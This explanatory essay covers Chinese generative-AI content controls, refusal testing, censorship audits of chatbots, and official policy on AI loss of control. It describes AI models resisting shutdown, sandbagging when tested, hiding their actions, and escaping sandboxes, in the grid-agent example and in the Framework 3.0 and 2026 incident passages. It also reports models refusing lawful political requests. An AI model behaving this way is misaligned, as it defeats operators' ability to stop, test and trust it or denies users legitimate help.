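# Political control and fear of losing control of AI in authoritarian states, with China as the main case

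## The question and the terms it needs

Authoritarian governments, whose citizens cannot remove them in free elections, have political reasons to control artificial intelligence (AI). A system that writes fluent text can help people criticise their rulers, but it can also help rulers watch and persuade them. China is the main case because it combines one-party rule with some of the most capable AI models in the world. Its government requires generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) to respect the Chinese Communist Party's political limits. Since 2024, Chinese officials have also warned in policy documents of a seemingly different danger, that AI might escape human control.

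Top Chinese officials expressed both worries in the summer of 2026. In July China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for timely measures to prevent loss of control (失控 in Chinese), according to *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua. Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major risks from AI. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen's first warning was about threats to political, institutional and ideological security.

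Both men want AI under control, and they may be making the same point. Xi's worry could be an extension of Chen's, or it could have a separate origin and share only a word with it. The answer has practical consequences. If fear for the Party's rule makes Chinese officials take runaway AI more seriously, the most anxious parts of the state are also the most likely to act against it. If that fear instead uses up the people and money needed to prevent runaway AI, anxious rulers make the problem worse.

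### Regime security and political security

Ayoob (1991), in *The Security Problematic of the Third World*, argued that Western security writers' long-held assumption that a state's enemies are foreign and armed explains little about most postcolonial states. He pointed to a study he had co-edited of Southeast Asian leaders, which concluded that most of them worried chiefly about internal threats to their state structures and regimes. He therefore defined security by vulnerability, so that a state or regime is secure to the extent that nothing threatens to bring down or seriously weaken its territory, its institutions or the people who preside over them. Under this definition, debt or even famine becomes a security problem only when it grows acute enough to endanger the state or its governing elite.

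Ayoob's definition covers the state and its rulers together, but their interests can diverge from those of the population. Buzan's *People, states and fear* (2007) examines how states and societies pursue freedom from threat, and part of it covers the state as a source of threat to individuals. Buzan also separates the idea of a state from its institutions and physical base. This distinction is useful for China, where the ruling party guards an official ideology as well as offices and borders. The textbook chapter *Regime Security* has the narrowest of the three definitions, under which a regime is secure when its governing elites are safe from violent challenges to their rule. Its main example is Syria under the Assad family. A regime that cannot or will not protect all its people creates enemies at home and then has to manage them by coercion and accommodation.

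Regime security is the safety of the rulers and their hold on power, as distinct from the safety of the country or its people. Svolik, a political scientist who uses game theory to study dictatorships, finds this concern in strong states as well as in the weak states that the literature first studied. In his account, every dictator faces threats from the masses and from fellow members of the elite. His cases include China, which is not a weak state.

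The official Chinese term is political security (政治安全), which means protecting Party leadership, the socialist system and official ideology. This is broader than the textbook's definition, because a rumour or a doctrine can endanger political security without violence. For example, introducing his translation of Chen's article in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) says AI could produce persuasive, human-seeming political talk so cheaply that it threatens the Party's governing position.

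In April 2014 Xi set out what he calls a "holistic" approach to national security, which extends the word "security" to many fields, including the economy and the environment, and makes political security the foundation of the rest. In a Chinese document on AI, "national security" therefore covers the Party's hold on power as well as military threats and espionage, and the Party's hold on power often comes first. Chinese officials also separate internal from external threats less neatly than Ayoob did. Chen published a list of six kinds of threat to China in April 2026, and Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) puts foreign-backed subversion, which is both an internal and an external threat, at the top of it.

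### Loss of control, misuse and harmful content

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Suppose a power company lets an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) balance the load on its grid. Engineers notice that the agent is disconnecting the wrong substations, and they order it to stop. By then the agent has issued itself new passwords and started a second copy on a rented server, because a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. The agent keeps disconnecting substations, which nobody told it to do, and nobody can quickly stop it. If the engineers could fix the fault in a minute, it would be an ordinary bug rather than a loss of control.

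Chinese experts have had something similar in mind. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance that Chinese standards bodies released in September 2025. The framework recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and it recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such devices make sense only if one expects that an ordinary instruction to stop might fail.

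Misuse differs from loss of control because the system still does what its user wants, as when a group gets weapons advice from a chatbot. The Tsinghua University report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how terrorists and criminal groups might abuse advanced models. Chen's warning about political security is also mostly about misuse, since he blames hostile forces who use generative AI to fabricate rumours.

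Chinese texts do not always distinguish loss of control from misuse. Framework 2.0 uses the phrase "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" when discussing nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but the fear there is that extremists will obtain the knowledge, which is misuse by the definition above. By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a People's Daily essay on building a safe and controllable AI system, lists loss of control of a system (系统失控) and malicious misuse separately.

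Harmful content is output that someone, here usually the government, does not want people to see. A chatbot that describes how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 breaks China's political limits, but it is doing what its user asked, and the company that runs it can add a filter or take it offline. Content control means the rules and techniques that decide what a system may say, above all about politics. Output that gets past these controls embarrasses the developer, but as long as the developer can still correct the model or switch it off, it has not lost control in the sense that matters for the power grid.

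These cases suggest a simple way to tell the two worries apart. Regime security depends on who directs an AI system, while loss of control is about whether anyone does. A faction that plots a coup with the help of a perfectly obedient AI threatens the regime without any loss of control over the AI. The agent on the power grid has no political aims, and nobody controls it. The two dangers overlap, since a system that nobody directs is also one that the Party does not direct, and much of the argument over how they are related depends on how much that overlap matters.

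### The institutions

Three Chinese bodies come up repeatedly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and generative AI services, and Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, writes the technical requirements for generative AI. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), Chen's ministry, is China's civilian intelligence and political security service. Greitens (2025) describes its work as counterintelligence, state security, and surveillance at home and abroad, and finds that these tasks are central to how Xi governs.

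The MSS is the clearest example of a body that guards the regime. The CAC is harder to classify, because it polices political content and also guided the work on Framework 2.0, which includes passages on loss of control. TC260 combines still more interests. Its *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI applications, was written by people from government laboratories, a CAC data centre, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. If one office's documents express worry about both political control and losing control of AI, that therefore proves little about how the two worries are related. The staff may have let their thinking about one shape their thinking about the other, neglected one for the other, or just handled them as separate jobs.

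### Four hypotheses and what each predicts

Carry-over is the hypothesis that concern for political control produces or strengthens concern about loss of control of AI. The proposed mechanism is that a party that wants to control everything in the country will also want to control AI. Sheehan and Singer make this inference in passing when they list, among the Party's fears, the risk that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control.

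If carry-over is real, we would expect the bodies that guard the regime to raise the alarm before companies and science ministries do, and to argue from the needs of Party rule. We would also expect official concern to rise after political scares, and to appear in other authoritarian states whose rulers feel threatened, even those with no advanced AI industry. Ayoob's filter allows a finer test, because rulers who think about security as he describes would care about loss of control only so far as it endangers the state or themselves. A runaway agent that spread rumours would therefore trouble them more than one that ruined a drug trial.

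Alarm about AI counts in favour of carry-over only if it is about losing control of AI. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) issued early warnings about AI. Cai, in the South China Morning Post, reported one that mentioned ChatGPT and listed data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation among the risks. Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024) covers another, about AI tools that leak sensitive data. A ministry can fear all of this without considering that machines might escape their operators, so warnings of this kind should not count.

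Crowding out is the hypothesis that political control takes attention, money or information away from work on loss of control. A regulator employs only so many testers, and a company can assign only so many engineers to compliance. Information is lost when people are afraid to report embarrassing failures, because engineers at other companies cannot learn from them. If crowding out is happening, then as work on political control grows, work on loss of control should lag or fall by countable measures such as binding rules, required tests, staff and published research.

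Some evidence fits the crowding-out hypothesis. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while the framework that discusses loss of control is not binding. But timing could explain the same pattern, since chatbots that talk about politics reached the public well before agents that could plausibly evade an operator. Ranking political security first also doesn't show that it displaced other risks, because a minister may still fund work on those. Crowding out means that China would do more work on loss of control if it did not have to control political content. If both kinds of work grow together, the strong version of the hypothesis is false. A weaker version, that loss-of-control work would otherwise have grown faster, could still be true, but it is very hard to test without a comparable country or company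 that lacks the political burden.

Conflation means treating political control and human control of AI as one thing. The policy word "controllable" (可控) makes this easy to do. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, that the "control" in it can refer to politics, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. The causal claim is that the shared word changes what people do. Officials might accept a model's good political behaviour as evidence that it is safe in general. If so, there should be requirements for "controllable" AI with no separate test of whether people can stop the system. Foreign analysts can make the same mistake by citing a sentence about Chinese-made chips as proof that Beijing fears runaway AI, or by dismissing a real warning as more censorship. In that case,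 reading the passage in context should show that their interpretation is wrong.

Zhang's essay lists loss of control and misuse separately, which is slight evidence that Chinese writers can distinguish among AI risks. But it is only one essay, by the head of a regional academy of social sciences, and it does not directly address the distinction between political and human control. Conflating the two can also create false evidence for carry-over, because anyone who counts every "controllable" as a reference to loss of control will conclude that security officials talk about it constantly.

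The two concerns may also have separate causes. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests two possible causes of the fear of losing control. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, but they became more proactive as those models approached the frontier. Chinese leaders also want credibility abroad, so they have reason to show that they share international concerns. If these are the causes, official warnings would follow advances in capability and foreign debates, regardless of the political mood at home. Scientists and diplomats would be prominent among the people giving the warnings, and democracies, which have no ruling party to protect, would produce similar ones.

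Lu's two possible explanations for the warnings, diplomacy and growing AI capability, can also be distinguished. If diplomacy were the only motive, the warnings would appear mostly in speeches to foreigners and lead to little at home. Sheehan and Singer considered this for Framework 2.0 and concluded that its audience was mainly domestic. The first version had already led to Chinese technical standards, and officials released the second at a national cybersecurity event when they could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. The second version did come with an official English translation, so diplomacy was probably still a motive. Growing capability remains a good explanation whether or not diplomacy played a part.

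More than one of the four can be true, because they can hold at different levels. Xi and his colleagues might fear runaway AI because they fear for the Party, which would be carry-over among leaders. A ministry might then write both concerns into one vague requirement. A company that has to satisfy the ministry might assign its engineers to political content, where failure is punished quickly, and leave tests of runaway behaviour for later. The relationship can also change over time. Political fear might first put loss of control on the agenda, and the demands of censorship might later take resources away from that work. A speech by Xi is therefore evidence about leaders, while evidence about what a company does has to come from what it tests and whom it hires.

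## How China controls what generative AI says about politics

Chinese regulators specify in unusual detail what a company must check before it offers a chatbot to the public. A 2023 government regulation sets out the general duties, and a technical standard turns them into word lists and percentages that engineers can apply.

### Who has to follow the 2023 rules

Seven Chinese central government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The regulation took effect that August.

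Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. Their services must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The article also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, along with false and harmful information. The remaining duties, which would be unremarkable in most countries, are to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, protect people's privacy, reputation and health, and make services more transparent and accurate. Article 9 makes providers responsible as the producers of the content, so a company probably can't excuse a subversive answer by saying that a user asked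 for it.

These duties apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API) that other companies' apps can call. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use it without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore give its own analysts a chatbot, and a laboratory can train and run a model of any size, without coming under the regulation.

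Under Article 17, providers of public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The regulation doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably covers a chatbot that can discuss the news. These requirements therefore depend on a service having a public audience. This makes sense if the worry is political, because a text that nobody outside a laboratory reads can't bring a crowd onto the street. However, an AI agent could escape its operators without ever having had a public user.

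### Thirty-one risks, and whom they protect

The standards committee, TC260, turned the duties of Article 4 into a list of 31 risks. The list is an appendix to its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document released in February 2024 after a preliminary draft in October 2023. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, replaced that document on November 1, 2025, and keeps the list almost word for word. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, means that it is recommended, not mandatory. But officials use it to support filing, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. The standard's drafters came from DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and other companies, and from a research institute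 of the Ministry of Public Security.

Eight of the risks are listed under socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, matter mainly in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly about protecting the regime: incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, and incitement of separatism or social instability. Even these rules protect more than the Party, since any state has an interest in its own security. Officials could stretch three others to cover dissent: extremism, false and harmful information, and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. Chen Yixin's complaint about hostile forces spreading rumours shows how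 easily officials can treat an alleged falsehood as a political offence. The other 25 risks mostly concern ordinary protections for users, businesses and third parties. Treating the whole system as censorship therefore overstates how much of a company's compliance work is political.

A simple count of the risks somewhat understates the political part, because the standard's appendix weights them unequally. A company needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each risk under socialist values, at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and no minimum for commercial violations or individual rights. It also needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk under socialist values or discrimination and at least 20 for each of the rest. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,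 doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. They give the example of procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data, which would protect individuals and authors.

### Testing the data and the model

A company must start by checking a random sample of each data source, such as a website or a purchased archive, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means any of the risks except the two about accuracy, the company may not use the source. After collection, it samples again and applies the same limit. It then filters the remaining data with keywords, classification models (which sort text into categories) and human spot checks. To test the result, staff read at least 4,000 random items, at least 96% of which must be clean, and software scans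 at least 10% of the data, at least 98% of which must be clean.

Next, the company trains the model to avoid the 31 risks. One method is fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that staff have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer has to approve each label. The pass rate for content applies to the model's output before any further processing. A company therefore can't pass just by filtering the output of a model that breaks the rules, which gives it a reason to build the political limits into the model.

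In the content test, people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 random questions from the company's own question bank, and software checks its answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 drawn from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

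Suppose a company is preparing a chatbot. It rejects an archive of forum posts because 130 of the 2,000 posts it sampled (6.5%) were unacceptable. Staff then read 4,000 items from the remaining data and find 120 bad ones, so 97% are clean. Software finds 98.5% of the items it checks clean, and the data pass. The model's performance depends on how cautious the engineers make it, and they need three attempts to get this right.

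| Test | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers out of 1,000, checked by people | at least 900 | 950 | 915 | 935 |
| Clean answers out of 1,000, checked by software | at least 900 | 945 | 910 | 930 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should refuse | at least 285 | 291 | 276 | 287 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should answer | at most 15 | 36 | 9 | 13 |
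| Result | | fails | fails | passes |

Version 1 gives the fewest forbidden answers, but it fails because it refuses 12% of the questions it should answer. A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so without a limit on refusals, a company could get a perfect score with a chatbot that refuses every question. The engineers then make the model refuse less often, but Version 2 answers 24 questions that it should refuse, nine more than allowed. Version 3 meets both refusal limits, each by a margin of two questions.

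The questions that a model should answer include political ones. There must be at least 20 on each of several topics, including China's system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A question about how the National People's Congress works would probably belong here, while a request for a leaflet calling for the Party's overthrow would belong in the bank of questions the model should refuse. A chatbot that refuses every question about Chinese politics could therefore fail, so the company has to train it to give acceptable answers.

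The refusal test is also stricter about politics than the content test. If a bank of 2,000 content questions has the minimum of 50 on each of the three risks that plainly concern protecting the regime, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 75 of these political questions. A model could give forbidden answers to all 75 and still pass with 92.5%, if its other answers were clean. A minimal refusal bank has 500 questions, 60 of them on the same three risks, so a draw of 300 would include about 36. A model that answered all 36 would refuse at most 88% of the sample and fail.

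Most of these figures are the same in both versions, but some became less binding in 2025, when they moved from the main text to an appendix "for reference". These are the refusal rates, the 96% and 98% data checks, and the sizes of the word lists and question banks. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for content stayed in the main text. The main text also keeps the instruction for companies to refuse extreme questions and answer all others, but without a number. The drafters also merged two software tests of the model's answers into one.

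The new standard drops several of TC260's earlier rules. These required companies that build on someone else's model to choose one already on file, banned the use of officially blocked information as training data, and told companies to steer conversations toward "positive" content. A sentence about long-term risks is also gone. The new standard adds rules for models that run on a phone or other device, which need their own keyword library and must update it when the device is online. It also requires companies to inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). The political entries on the risk list did not change, so officials seem to have given companies more freedom in how they comply while keeping the same political limits.

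### Filing, monitoring and enforcement

After finishing its assessment, the company files through the local office of the CAC. Under the 2024 requirements, the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal assessments had to sign the report, which made them answerable for it. A company that failed an item could still proceed, but it had to explain the failure and record that it met the requirements "partially", leaving the decision to the regulator.

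A company that trains its own model and offers it to the public files with the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An app that calls a model already on file needs only local registration. Apps must show users the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, along with 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is 497 new filings in ten months, so the process has not stopped companies from launching chatbots at a growing rate.

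Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe the procedure as government approval of all Chinese models before release. This is too broad, because the filing duty applies only to public services with some influence on opinion, not to models as such. But filing seems to involve more than paperwork. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment analysis which found that special CAC teams audited models and focused strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. If so, politics gets more attention in practice than one would expect from three risks out of 31.

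A provider's duties continue after launch. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, cutting them off if necessary, and report them. The 2025 standard also calls for providers to screen what users type and have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. In 2024, providers were to take measures such as suspension against a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set and announce their own thresholds. They should also update their test questions every month and their keywords every week, so a new scandal could be on the forbidden list within days.

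Under Article 21, regulators start with warnings, public criticism and orders to fix the problem. If a company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, and crimes go to the courts. Much of the visible enforcement has come in campaigns. According to the CAC report that Pan and Xu quote, during a campaign from April to July 2025 the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 and another firm improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator thus treated political and sexual material as the same kind of filtering problem, and it policed training data as well as answers.

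The enforcement figures for 2026 are large, but it is hard to tell how much of the activity is political. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened their review of training data and answers for their respective chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to new sector-specific rules and to the duty to label AI-generated content, which began in September 2025. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and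 Jimeng AI over labels. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) covers a batch of cases that the CAC published in September 2026, which involved labelling and an intermediary that sold access to large models.

These cases look more like consumer protection than censorship. But they are weak evidence of how much political enforcement takes place, because a company that corrects its model during filing or after a private audit would not normally appear in a list of penalties. The models' answers are better evidence of it.

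### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The topics came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest refusal rate for a model from outside China was 2.8%.

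The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the foreign models in this part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who doesn't know who Liu was can't tell that anything is missing, so a false answer is in some ways more effective censorship than a refusal. But models also make things up when they know little about a topic, so Pan and Xu can't attribute every error to political control.

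Chinese models might refuse more for reasons other than regulation, such as weaker technology or already censored training data. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions from the same set, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. They also asked the questions in English. Censored training data should increase refusals mainly in Chinese. Refusals were more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 regulation took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and three of the four Chinese models in the study date from 2023.

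Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a design that better isolates the political trigger for refusals. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% about the foreign democracy and 28.5% about the invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user toward official channels. The models could clearly help with such requests, so something about China itself made them refuse.

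Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, whether for or against the government. They refused 23.6% of requests that only expressed support for the government and 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in its support. For requests against the government, the figures were 41.7% and 65.7%. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. This fits a concern for regime security better than a simple dislike of criticism, because a regime has reason to fear any crowd it did not organise.

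The refusals nevertheless go further than that logic requires, since the models declined 41.7% of requests for criticism that did not involve mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three that never declined the task correctly classified non-mobilising criticism 95.2% of the time, so an inability to distinguish criticism from mobilisation does not explain the refusals. One possible reason is that a developer risks more from a forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal, but the study could not separate this from the effects of general safety training or of the training data. The standard's 5% limit on refusals may do little to discourage such caution, because it applies only to questions in a company's own bank, and a company has little reason to include petitions.

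American models in the study also refused more requests about China (22.9%) than about the foreign democracy (none), so this pattern is not unique to Chinese models. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared how models responded to requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as election manipulation, and to other harmful requests of similar severity. Chinese models refused the political requests relatively more often than American models did, by 18.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers excluded two permissive American models. There is therefore good evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics as a special case, but weak evidence that they are more likely to refuse politically harmful requests in general.

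The choice of language affects what an audit finds. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the extra refusals for requests about China shrank by about 42 points, partly because the models more often deflected by sending users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Such answers, which a count of open refusals misses, made up 23% of the Chinese responses and about 2% of the English ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models every two weeks and found that DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics in both languages. Freedom of speech and liberalism in China stood out in English, while the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule stood out in Chinese.

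Some of this control comes from filters outside the model, and some from the model itself. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics and found that the company's interface sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 have an internal feature, a pattern of activity in the network, that corresponds to agreement with Chinese government positions. People abroad who download a model get whatever was trained into it, but not the filters, which stay on the company's servers.

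Political slant in AI models also has sources other than AI rules. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) finds that commercial models give more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and links this difference to state-controlled media. Even a developer with no duty to the CAC may therefore produce a model that leans toward the Party's view.

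Political refusals can also distort measurements of safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models assist with information operations, compared requests based on harmless claims with requests based on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless ones and 18% of the critical ones. Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, complied with 70% and 83% respectively. Part of DeepSeek's low overall compliance rate comes from censorship, which is unrelated to whether a claim is false or harmful, so the rate can overstate how well the model recognises propaganda and declines to write it.

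## How AI escaping human control entered Chinese official policy

The idea that AI might escape human control entered Chinese policy through technical guidance, when the country's rules on political content already had legal force. This was more than two years before the earliest clear case of Xi Jinping using the word 失控 (loss of control) about AI. Most of what officials have written about the idea since is also guidance.

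### A sentence in the chatbot requirements

China first described an explicit loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had already raised the subject in its *Basic Safety Requirements* of February 2024, which also set minimum numbers of forbidden keywords and test questions. TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It mentioned malware and biological or chemical weapons in the same sentence.

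The two dates are compatible because official concern about the relevant abilities goes back at least to February 2024, while the first full scenario dates from September. In February TC260 named three abilities but did not describe what an AI might do with them. A model that can copy itself, for example, is still under control if its operators can delete the copies. In September TC260 described a course of events that ends with AI competing with humans for control.

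The February sentence had limited significance. It came just after a reminder that providers have safety work to do beyond meeting the document's requirements. The document set pass rates only for the 31 content and consumer risks, so a developer could meet all of them without checking whether its model could copy itself.

The national standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued on April 25, 2025 no longer included the sentence. That afternoon, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks. The timing probably means little, because a standard takes months to draft. The drafters may have thought that long-term risks now belonged in TC260's general framework on AI safety. But the filing process gave companies a reason to follow the chatbot requirements, and the framework has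 no such process.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on September 9, 2024. Its stated purpose was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic proposals, and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The committee has published a new version every September since, under the CAC's guidance.

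| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI might escape control | It gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | It makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | It improves itself faster than people can foresee or direct, or breaks rules to finish a task |
| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, with runaway agents as the main example |
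| AI agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a nine-page appendix |

The 2024 drafters wrote only that they could not rule the scenario out. They also included self-awareness as one of its steps, which makes the danger seem needlessly remote. The runaway agent on the power grid, for instance, would not need to be self-aware.

In 2025 the drafters added a governing principle to the scenario. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and referred to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario. Sheehan and Singer point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI in which loss of control comes first. They also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important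 changes in the new version.

Version 2.0's new system for grading AI risks is a less dramatic addition but may matter more. The grade depends on how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and on what scale. Because intelligence is a factor, the grading could in principle cover a powerful model that a laboratory runs only internally, which the 2023 regulation on generative AI does not. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading, so it evidently wanted regulators to use the system.

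By 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* could cite reported incidents as well as possible risks. According to industry reports cited in a text box, some models refused users' orders to stop and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments and intruded into real systems to get better scores. The framework warns that such behaviour makes AI harder to operate and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable. A model that disables its own shutdown script comes close to loss of control as defined earlier, because it acts to keep an order from taking effect. Whether this meets the definition depends on whether its operators have another way to stop it.

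The drafters name no models, but both American and Chinese systems had bypassed controls that summer. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, investigated a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the British AI Security Institute.

Looking further ahead, the drafters write in the preface that AI shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people need to be alert to whether it will outrun human foresight and control. They also want research on rules everyone could agree on for catastrophic AI risks.

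The 2026 classification of risks covers loss of control in two places. It lists escape from human control (脱离人类控制) among the "derivative" risks, which arise from AI's effects on society, ethics and the environment. It lists models that deceive their testers or refuse instructions among the "inherent" risks, along with hallucination and weak safeguards. Treating disobedience as a technical flaw makes it easier to regulate, because a standards committee can write a test for whether a model obeys a shutdown command much more easily than one for whether AI will some day seek power.

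Agents get the most new attention. The drafters divide the risks from agents into misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. A separate category covers robots and other "embodied" AI, and its listed dangers include a single machine going out of control and the failure spreading through a group. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said the reason is that what an agent does in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

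The drafters also find fault with both ways of releasing a model. Outsiders can't easily audit the safeguards of a closed model, while users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). Once an open-weight model has been widely copied, no one can fix a dangerous flaw in every copy, even if the developer has promised to.

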